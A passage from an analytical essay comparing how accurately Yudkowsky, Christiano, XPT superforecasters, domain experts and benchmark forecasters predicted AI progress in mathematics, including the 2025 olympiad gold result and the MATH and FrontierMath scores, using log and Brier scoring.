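log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit in Yudkowsky's favour.

If AI had not won gold, the relevant probabilities would have been 84% and 92%, and the gap would have been

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits in Christiano's favour.

The payoffs are lopsided because both men thought Christiano's side was likely to win, so he stood to gain little from being right. He would have needed about eight such wins to make up for this one loss.

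Brier scores, where lower is better, rank them the same way. Yudkowsky gets (1 − 0.16)² ≈ 0.71 and Christiano gets (1 − 0.08)² ≈ 0.85. Yudkowsky won the bet, but a 50% forecast would have scored much better than his, at 0.25.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal was unlikely, though Yudkowsky was less sure, so it is wrong to say that Yudkowsky predicted it. The result doesn't show that either man forecast badly, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

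The two scores differ on how large Yudkowsky's win was. If Christiano had said one third and Yudkowsky two thirds, the log scores would still have differed by exactly 1 bit, because the ratio is still two, but the gap in Brier scores would have been 0.33 instead of 0.14. Christiano used the same pair of numbers in the comments. He guessed that Yudkowsky would want more credit for a gold medal than for being right at two thirds against one third, and said that if so, Yudkowsky should state a higher probability beforehand. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have won 2 bits instead of 1, but he would have risked losing 0.44 bits instead of 0.13.

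Yudkowsky's one-bit lead also depends on details that could easily have been different. If Christiano had kept his earlier 4% for gold, he would have lost 2 bits. The deadline was also somewhat unclear. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano meant a system built before the exam. Christiano wrote on Manifold that he would probably have said 10% for a version that let companies attempt the 2025 exam until the end of the year. On that version, Yudkowsky's lead would be 0.68 bits.

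A side bet could have nearly cancelled Christiano's loss. In November 2021 he gave a 20% chance that a gold-winning AI would solve all six problems, and guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50%. The AIs that won gold solved five. If Yudkowsky had accepted the 50%, Christiano would have won back log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or 0.68 bits.

### People who gave higher numbers

Several people put the chance of gold higher than Yudkowsky did. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%. Asked why, the commenter offered only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought and that recent results were the start of larger advances. Another commenter expected most people working in deep learning to go above 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would side with him, but he was uneasy about a prediction that so many informed people might reject.

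Traders were even more confident. Soon after the Manifold market opened in early 2022, one of them bet the price down from 58% to 40% and still thought it much too high. The price was closer to the outcome than either man's forecast, but it is weak evidence of what anyone believed, because traders were using play money in a new market that wouldn't pay out for years.

| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Probability | Brier score | Log score | Lead over Christiano |
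|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | −3.64 | – |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | −2.64 | 1.00 bits |
| Commenter on the post | 30% | 0.49 | −1.74 | 1.91 bits |
| Manifold, early 2022 | 40% | 0.36 | −1.32 | 2.32 bits |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.25 | −1.00 | 2.64 bits |

The commenter who gave 30% on a hunch beat Yudkowsky by nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. A one-bit lead is therefore too little evidence to treat someone as an authority on AI.

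The best-argued comment came from a former olympiad silver medallist who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a similar but harder contest. The juror thought that Christiano's probabilities for gold and for the hardest problem were too close together. Olympiad juries don't mind if a problem can be solved by thousands of lines of calculation, since no student could finish them in time, but a computer can. A program that solved geometry problems this way would often collect 14 points. For gold, it would then need to solve an easy combinatorics problem, which the juror thought AI would more likely than not be able to do by 2024, and a medium problem in algebra or number theory. On the 2015 exam, a program that combined these abilities might have scored 35 points with no hope of solving problem 6, which was combinatorics.

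Ten years after that exam, AI scored 35 points and failed to solve problem 6, a combinatorics problem. The juror was right that AI could reach gold well before it could solve the hardest problem. The reasoning behind that forecast was less accurate, because the systems that reached gold were general language models rather than collections of special-purpose solvers.

Another commenter had argued the opposite, that solving the "hardest" problem was the more likely of the two events. Problem 3 in 2005, for example, has a one-line proof if the computer has the right tool for writing expressions as sums of squares. Christiano accepted that something similar could happen again, though he thought juries had become much less likely to put such a problem in a hard slot.

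The person who bet $500 against Michael Vassar took even odds in early 2023, which implies a probability above 50%. According to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, language models already had good intuitions about what to try next, but they wrote one attempt from start to finish and discarded all of it if it failed. The bettor argued that better search would fix this, and that the model could then improve by practising on its own because a computer can check a formal proof. This describes AlphaProof better than the systems that won gold. The bettor had a year more evidence than Christiano and Yudkowsky, so ranking the three together would be unfair.

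### Whether the winner's weight should double

Christiano originally wrote in his post that anyone who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if AI won gold, and Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if it didn't.

The rule follows from treating the two men as experts in a mixture. Each starts with half the weight, so the combined forecast is 12%. After gold, each man's weight is multiplied by the probability he gave to gold, which yields 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 for Yudkowsky and 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 for Christiano. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are two thirds for Yudkowsky and one third for Christiano. Christiano pointed out that a prediction market gives the same numbers if both men use the Kelly rule, which means betting to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. If each starts with 1,000 units, they trade at 12%, and Christiano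 puts up 333 units against Yudkowsky's 45. Gold leaves Christiano with 667 units and Yudkowsky with 1,333.

One commenter agreed that the bet was worth one bit but said no one should double a weight because of it. The commenter would multiply Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 if an AI won gold, and Christiano's by about 1.005 otherwise, mainly because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. A factor of 1.05 is 0.07 bits, about a fourteenth of the one bit the formula gives.

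Christiano largely conceded. He moved the rule to a footnote, where he still called it "a very natural algorithm" but added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way. He explained in the comments that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people want to know whose general picture of AI is right. He added that people also have other evidence about the two men, and that the bet isn't independent of it.

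He was right to retreat, because the mixture formula assumes that each probability accurately expresses the view being tested, and these didn't. Christiano doubled his own forecast for gold in the week he looked at the old exams, without any news about AI, so an afternoon's reading moved his forecast by as much as the gap between him and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky got his figure by doubling somebody else's. Suppose that with more work Christiano's picture of AI would have implied 12% and Yudkowsky's 14%. Gold would then favour Yudkowsky's picture by log₂(14/12), or about 0.2 bits, which should raise someone's confidence in it from 50% to 54%.

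The way they chose the question weakens the evidence further. Christiano wrote on Manifold that Yudkowsky had picked the statement he most disagreed with from everything Christiano had said. Anyone who makes many quick judgements will make some bad ones, and an opponent who can choose among them will find those. Christiano also thought he had made the classic mistake of overrating the difficulty of a subject he knew well, and that he had kept his final number down because he wanted to stay consistent with his first answer.

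But he thought that explained only part of the miss. Shortly before the 2025 exam, he wrote that the main thing was that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had specifically feared that a traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year with a cutoff of 28 or less. Epoch AI found that five of the 2025 problems were fairly easy, but that only partly offsets the higher cutoff of 35.

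### What Christiano said gold would mean

Whether to trust Yudkowsky more is a separate question from what to believe about AI, because a gold medal is direct evidence about the technology, whoever predicted it. Christiano said in advance how much a gold medal would change his views on two questions. People do this less often than they make forecasts, and it is arguably more useful.

The first was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would double the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating gold as one bit of evidence. Combined with his 8% forecast for gold, these figures imply that he gave gold about a 13% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and about 6% if it wasn't. They also imply that four olympiads without an AI gold medal would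 have lowered his 25% only to about 24%.

He would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, the abrupt kind that Yudkowsky expects, from 30% to 50%. This is a slightly larger update, about 1.2 bits. He reasoned that gold by 2025 would suggest that social factors and engineering effort determine how fast AI advances, rather than slow, smooth scaling. He would also take it as a sign that his error bars were too narrow in general, which would support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

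People who quote these figures tend to leave out Christiano's qualification that his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction" if AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so by his own terms, 40% and 50% are upper limits on how far this result should have moved him.

Forecasters should have made part of the update before the result was announced in July 2025. The Manifold market stood at 45% three days before the exam. Someone who followed Christiano's numbers and trusted that price should already have been at about 31% on transformative AI by 2040 (0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 24%), so the announcement should have raised their estimate by at most nine percentage points.

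He later drew a stronger conclusion about an earlier gold medal, writing in a comment on the $500 bet (evidently his) that gold in 2023 would lead him to expect transformative AI well before 2030. AI did not reach gold until 2025.

Christiano also listed what the bet would not test. It would reveal little about deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It couldn't test whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving, and a sudden advance in a neglected field is compatible with smooth progress elsewhere. Nor would it test whether investors will invest heavily in economically important uses of AI before any takeoff, since theorem proving has little economic value. It would barely test trend extrapolation, because in 2021 there was hardly any trend in AI olympiad results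 to extrapolate. He described the bet as mostly a "brute test" of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

These exclusions remove most of what the two men originally argued about. They are also hard to reconcile with a 20-point rise in the probability of a hard takeoff, because the hard takeoff hypothesis is about whether progress is continuous. The update makes most sense if gold came as a sudden jump, and by 2025 some people thought it hadn't.

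*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argues that the gold-medal result was on trend. METR, an AI evaluation group, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they take skilled people. OpenAI's o3 model, released three months before the exam, succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes. The argument is based on two assumptions, that a company's internal models are six months ahead of its public ones and that task length doubles every three months in mathematics. Nine months of progress then gives three doublings, to 160 minutes, which is more than the average of 90 minutes that contestants have per problem.

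A critic replied that "was predictable" sounds like fitting the story to the result, and the calculation does depend on choices made after the result was known. With METR-style doubling every four months, the figure drops to 95 minutes, just above the threshold. Without the six-month lag, it is 40 minutes and the prediction fails. A forecaster in spring 2025 could still have used this method to reach roughly even odds, as Manifold's traders did by other methods. Gold therefore looks more like fast progress on a trend that nobody could see in 2021 than like the sudden jump that would favour Yudkowsky's view of takeoff.

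## How superforecasters and domain experts scored in the 2022 tournament

Christiano and Yudkowsky each spent a few hours thinking about the olympiad. Four months after they settled on their probabilities, a much larger group began forecasting the same event in the XPT, a tournament with prize money that covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and debated them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%.

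### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups to debate. Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). Participants could revise their forecasts after each debate. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

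The experts came from several fields, and the institute counts someone as a domain expert only on questions about their own field, so some of the AI questions had few domain experts. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) counts nine AI experts who gave a date for "advanced AI", against more than 30 superforecasters. On the risk of an AI catastrophe, Hadshar counts 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. (Hadshar gives the tournament totals as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which must be swapped.) The 8.6% for the olympiad could therefore come from very few people.

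The institute paid bonuses for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. It couldn't wait until 2100 to pay for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring". Under this method, participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted best earned more.

Despite the money, few people changed their minds. Some participants blamed the format. One, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then the participant had forgotten most of the details. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the tournament spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, in an account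 quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The institute counts 172 questions, presumably because it counts each date separately.

### Four results on AI

By mid-2025, 38 questions had known outcomes, including four about AI's performance on tests. The four tests were the olympiad; MATH, a set of school competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. AI did better on all four than either group had thought likely. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports it, and the experts' lead in log score.

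| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 | 1.9 bits |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 | 1.1 bits |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | – | – |

The institute describes the olympiad question as asking what year AI would "win a gold medal". It counted the July 2025 scores as meeting that description, although no AI system formally received a medal.

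On the olympiad question alone, the experts outscored the superforecasters by nearly twice as much as Yudkowsky outscored Christiano. But the experts' 8.6% was almost the same as Christiano's 8%, so if his forecast was bad, theirs was too. The superforecasters' 2.3% scored 1.8 bits worse than Christiano's forecast and 2.8 bits worse than Yudkowsky's.

These leads are less certain than they look, because a ratio between two small probabilities can change a lot when either moves by a percentage point or two. On the tournament's question about advanced AI, participants gave the years by which they thought it was 5%, 50% and 95% likely. If the olympiad question used the same format, the superforecasters' 2.3% is below the lowest probability participants gave a year for, so it depends on how the institute extended the curve below 5%. If the superforecasters' figure had been 4%, the experts' lead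 would be 1.1 bits.

A survey after the tournament provides more evidence that the participants' small probabilities were rough. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, according to Hadshar. In the same survey, the median for the same event by 2100 was 3%. The event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, so some respondents must have contradicted themselves.

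The gap on the three benchmarks also seems to come more from how likely each group thought extreme results were than from the scores they thought most likely. The original XPT report, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, found "little or no separation" between the groups in what they expected AI to score on the same benchmarks in 2030. The experts probably did better because they gave fast progress a higher probability, which is a useful skill but doesn't require a better understanding of AI.

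AI spending surprised the superforecasters too. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, as Astral Codex Ten notes. By mid-2023 a leak had suggested that training GPT-4 cost $63 million.

### One surprise or four

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, or 6 bits:

1.9 + 1.2 + 1.8 + 1.1 = 6.0 bits.

Someone who started with equal confidence in the two groups would then be more than 98% confident in the experts, but only 79% confident if they considered the olympiad result alone.

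However, multiplying is valid only if the four outcomes were independent, meaning that learning one would not have changed anyone's forecast of the others. They clearly weren't independent, because all four scores rose largely as language models got better, and a model that improves at contest problems usually improves at exam questions and reading comprehension too. A superforecaster who had learned in 2022 that AI would win gold in 2025 would surely have raised their forecast for MATH, which consists of much easier contest problems.

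The forecasts themselves give another reason to reject independence. Under independence, the experts' probability of all four outcomes would have been

0.086 × 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 ≈ 0.002,

or about 1 in 500. The superforecasters' would have been about 1 in 32,000. A single underlying surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, is a much better explanation than a coincidence that even the more accurate group would have put at 1 in 500.

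If winning gold guaranteed the other three outcomes, each group's probability of all four would equal its probability of gold, and the four results together would provide 1.9 bits of evidence, the same as the olympiad alone. A less extreme assumption is that, once told about the gold medal, superforecasters would have given each of the other outcomes 80% and experts 90%. Each benchmark would then add log₂(0.9 / 0.8), or 0.17 bits, for a total of 2.4 bits and odds of about 5 to 1. Those conditional probabilities are invented, since nobody asked the participants for them, but a total of about 2 bits is much easier to defend than 6.

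Anyone who gives 38 separate events a 2.3% chance each should expect about one to happen, so one bad miss doesn't prove bad judgement. Four related misses are closer to one mistake than to four independent ones, so the dependence also counts in the superforecasters' favour.

### The rest of the record

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Since the AI experts did better on the four AI questions, the superforecasters presumably did better on some of the others.

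Climate technology shows one way they did so. Both groups expected it to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes a year | 0.60 million tonnes a year | 0.01 million tonnes a year |

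The superforecasters' figure for carbon capture was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high.

The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, so the climate experts' mistakes don't directly count against the AI experts. But in both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, perhaps because people tend to enter fields they think are about to advance quickly. If so, the AI experts scored better partly because specialists in general expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to move fast. Two climate questions are too few to establish this tendency, though they fit the old complaint that experts oversell their own subject.

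Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did no better than extending the trend, and the evidence that it beat assuming no change is weak.

The institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This limits what we can learn from the groups' equal scores, because a cautious forecaster does well on such questions and badly on the rare one where something changes quickly. The "no change" algorithm would have given AI no chance of olympiad gold and received the worst possible score on that question. The AI results are a more relevant test of AGI forecasts, but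 there are far fewer of them. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' overall accuracy and their views on long-run risk.

The tournament also cast some doubt on reciprocal scoring, which the institute was testing as an early sign of whose long-range forecasts are reliable. Superforecasters did better at it than experts and were also more sceptical of fast progress, according to Hadshar. On the four AI tests, that scepticism made them less accurate. Their advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters may simply have known their colleagues well, since they are a small community who often discuss forecasts.

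### Whether the superforecasters had an excuse

Participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, which is the most common defence of the low ones. The timing makes a low forecast more understandable, but the domain experts had the same deadline and still gave gold nearly four times the probability that superforecasters did. Higher forecasts were also public by then, including Yudkowsky's 16% and the 40% on Manifold. The best score on MATH had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% in the year to the summer of 2022.

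The participants had also heard the argument for fast progress. In Hadshar's summary of the teams' written arguments, some teams pointed out that recent AI progress had beaten predictions and that other forecasters had recently moved their dates earlier. The reply was that this gave too much weight to the recent past. That was a reasonable position in 2022, but it is fair to score that judgement because both groups could see the evidence.

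McCluskey's account suggests that the judgement came from past disappointments, because many superforecasters suspected that the recent advances were the same kind of hype. McCluskey found this easy to understand, since someone who followed AI through the news would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with real AI always said to be about 30 years away. Looking up how often similar claims have come true is one of the things superforecasters do best. It worked poorly here because, in McCluskey's view, AI had gone from overhyped to underhyped within a few years.

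A better defence is that superforecasters normally update their forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this argument about a different comparison, in which the institute measured AI forecasting systems against forecasts that superforecasters had made in July 2024, mostly alone. Good Judgment calls discussion and updating essential to superforecasting, and cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. It has an interest in the answer because it provides superforecasters' forecasts to clients, but the point about updating is fair. Most superforecasters would presumably have raised their 2.3% forecast if asked again in 2024.

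The part about discussion doesn't apply to the XPT, where participants had months of discussion. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Discussion evidently brought the superforecasters closer together, and their final forecast for the olympiad was 2.3%.

Being able to update a forecast later is also less of an excuse for early errors about AGI than about most other subjects. People want AGI forecasts so that they can prepare years ahead, and a forecast that becomes accurate a few months before the event is of little use for this. Frequent updating doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Manifold's traders could update their forecasts every day, and they became less accurate as the 2025 exam approached.

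There is little evidence on whether the XPT's superforecasters would have updated much. According to an Astral Codex Ten essay, the institute asked a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most didn't. The essay mentions this while discussing the risk of catastrophe, so it may show little about their views on AI's progress. But the superforecasters in the institute's later LEAP survey expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do, which suggests that superforecasters as a group have changed their forecasts a lot since 2022.

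A commenter under the institute's announcement points out that the "short time horizons" on which superforecasters had proved themselves were at most two years. The gold medals came more than two and a half years after the forecasts closed, so the miss is less damaging to their reputation for short-range forecasting. But this doesn't reassure anyone relying on them to forecast AGI, which most of them expected decades later.

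The remaining defence of the superforecasters is that hardly anyone in the tournament knew much about AI. McCluskey, who dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The experts seemed to have qualified by publishing something respectable on one of the tournament's risks, and McCluskey felt as knowledgeable about AI risk as any of them. If the superforecasters had no real specialists to learn from, it is less surprising that they learned so little from months of debate. But in that case the experts had no great technical advantage, so the defence doesn't explain why the experts did better.

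More time might not have helped. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up study of 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI risk. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but their views hardly moved closer together. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have made them agree. The study was about catastrophe rather than mathematics, so it is only indirect evidence about what would have changed the olympiad forecasts.

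The experts' lead may have come from their social circle rather than their technical knowledge. About 42% of experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Commenters under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quote these figures, which cover experts in every field, from the full report. They also note that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One commenter suggests that the experts who joined were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, because entering a forecasting tournament is a much stranger choice for an academic than for a superforecaster. Such people would be quicker to take dramatic forecasts about AI seriously, and this helped them on the olympiad question. If so, the experts' better score is weak evidence for trusting AI researchers in general,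 most of whom never entered the tournament.

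## Forecasts of scores on mathematics benchmarks

The XPT forecasters' misses on AI could have been bad luck on one occasion. Forecasts of benchmark scores are a better way to check whether that is the explanation, because people have made them repeatedly since 2021, and the actual score shows how far off each forecast was and in which direction. These forecasts have been too low much more often than too high, though some one-year forecasts have been very good.

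### The MATH forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had created MATH, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on MATH and three other benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, far in the tail of their predicted distribution, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

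The forecasters had expected AI to pass 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. AI got there three years early.

Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts resolved. If it had published a day later, the score at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. A publication date can therefore greatly change how accurate a single forecast looks, which is a good reason to look at several.

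Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution its forecasters could enter, which gives them an excuse. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a special interest in AI, which used a tool without that limit. The 50.3% result was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who had posted his own forecast, commented that even with a better interface the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile.

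Another commenter suggested that it might have helped to look at how fast scores rise just after a benchmark's release. On LAMBADA, a language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter admitted thinking of this method only afterwards.

AI also beat the forecasts on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and on a video benchmark. But progress was slower than expected on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognise images altered to fool it.

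A year later the forecasts were much better. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the distribution Steinhardt had published the previous July, so his forecast was slightly too high. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that Metaculus users made a similar forecast and the result fell within the Hypermind forecasters' range. He ranks Metaculus and himself above the XPT's experts, and the experts above its superforecasters. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% using a tool for running code, but the benchmark's rules did not allow calculators.

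Forecasters in 2021 had to predict Minerva's jump in scores, whereas everyone forecasting scores for 2023 had already seen it. Progress in the year after the jump was also smaller and came mostly from sources Steinhardt had listed in advance.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, which Metaculus ran as a tournament with prizes. By June 2023, 69 had clear outcomes. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though by no more than chance could explain.

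Prieto is cautious about one obvious interpretation, that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Some of the computing questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on when conferences fall. Most of the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

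The tournament's forecasts were not very accurate overall. Metaculus uses a log score on which spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero, and higher is better. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type. About 30% of the predictions did worse than an even spread.

Prieto also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. So when the Hypermind forecasters made their predictions a month later, they had no established record of underestimates to correct for, unlike the forecasters who came after them.

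### FrontierMath at the end of 2025

FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. About a quarter of the problems in Tiers 1–3 are at the level of a strong undergraduate or an olympiad contestant, half need graduate-level knowledge, and a quarter need a specialist. Tier 4 is harder, and Epoch AI reports its scores separately. The figures below are for Tiers 1–3.

The most accurate forecast came from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their AI careers, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

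This is less impressive than it looks, because the combined median landed almost exactly between the opposite errors of two groups. When the survey opened, the best score was 2%. OpenAI then announced its o3 model with a score of 24%, and the organisers updated the figure they showed respondents. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before o3 and about 10% above it afterwards. If these are percentage points, early respondents expected about 11% and late respondents about 51%.

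The late group may have overshot partly because 24% was too high a starting point. That score came from OpenAI's own test, but the forecasts were judged by Epoch AI's tests, where o3's best score was 18.7%. An Epoch analyst also forecast too high a score, writing in May 2025 that it would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year.

The respondents' uncertainty ranges are better evidence of forecasting skill. Of the 132 people who gave a valid 80% interval for FrontierMath, 76.5% gave one that contained the actual score, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. Some of their median forecasts for the survey's other benchmarks were too low and others were too high. The median forecast was 62% for a cybersecurity benchmark on which AI's final score was 82%, and 88% for a software benchmark on which it was 80.9%. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmark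 scores about as accurately as those who expected it later.

Traders with much less time to go did worse. In late October 2025, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gave a 57% chance to a score of 35% or less and only 27% to a score of 40% or more. The best score on a single run was then 29%. But in the same month, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported that at least one model had solved 57% of the problems at least once. If a model can occasionally find the right idea for a problem, a slightly better model will probably find it more often, so traders who looked only at the 29% missed a sign that scores were likely to rise.

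### The longer forecasts

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, asked for forecasts for three dates. The organisers told participants that the best score so far was 19%, achieved by OpenAI's o4-mini in April. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts, while the public expected much less progress. Each participant also gave a 25th and a 75th percentile, and the table shows the experts' median for each.

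| Forecast for | Experts' median | Experts' 25th to 75th percentile | Public's median | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 23–41% | 27% | About 41% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 52–93% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |

The experts' forecast for 2025 was somewhat low, but the result was just inside their range. The forecasts for later years were much worse. By September 2026 AI had passed the top of the experts' range for 2030, more than four years early. Only 23% of experts had expected a score above 90% by then.

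The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI released its corrected version of FrontierMath between them. The correction raised scores across the board, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Under LEAP's resolution criteria, if Epoch changes the problems, the organisers should have models tested on the version from April 2025. A model gets no credit for a correct answer when that version's answer key is wrong, so the official score for 2027 could be well below 94%. It would have to be very far below 94% for the experts' median of 55% to be close.

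In their written reasons, some experts expected an S-curve, with progress speeding up as scores approached 50%. Others agreed on the S-curve but thought the fastest part was already over. That view was hard to justify at a score of 19%, since a symmetrical S-curve that runs from 0 to 100% is steepest in the middle. It would make sense only if something prevented AI from ever solving most of the problems. One mathematician on the panel believed this, and doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics.

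LEAP's organisers found a similar underestimate in programming. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter points out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but a difference of a few problems made the miss look very large.

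### How Todd explains his own errors

Benjamin Todd joined LEAP in August 2025. In his later review, he says he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and that he was more bullish than most. If so, his 2026 forecast was far too low, since AI had scored 94% by September 2026.

But Todd probably has the date wrong. LEAP's question was about 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so the 32% was most likely a forecast for the end of 2025. This would also explain why Todd calls it bullish, since the experts' median for that date was 31%. A model had already scored 29% in the month he joined, and he expected 97% by 2030, so 32% would have been a strangely low forecast for sixteen months later. On this reading, his first forecast was about nine points too low. As for his second, a model scored close to 97% about four years earlier than he forecast.

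Todd gives two main reasons for his early errors. One is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the slow trend and the fast one. This sensibly limits the error, but it can produce a number that is unlikely under either trend. If the slow trend leads to 31% and the fast one to 77%, the halfway forecast is 54%, which is 23 points off whichever trend continues. Giving some probability to each trend would be more informative.

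The other reason is that he thought about scores on a linear scale. Going from 2% to 4% may take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because in both cases the score doubles. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect the same progress to lift the score only from 10% to 12%.

Suppose a score rises from 2% to 10% in a year. There are at least three ways to extend the trend. A straight line adds eight points every year. An exponential curve multiplies the score by five every year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but it soon passes 100%. A logistic curve avoids this by multiplying the odds, meaning the ratio of solved problems to unsolved ones. The odds here go from 2:98 to 10:90, a factor of about 5.4. Another year at the same rate gives

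(10/90) × 5.44 ≈ 0.605, and 0.605 / (1 + 0.605) ≈ 38%.

| Year | Straight line | Exponential | Logistic |
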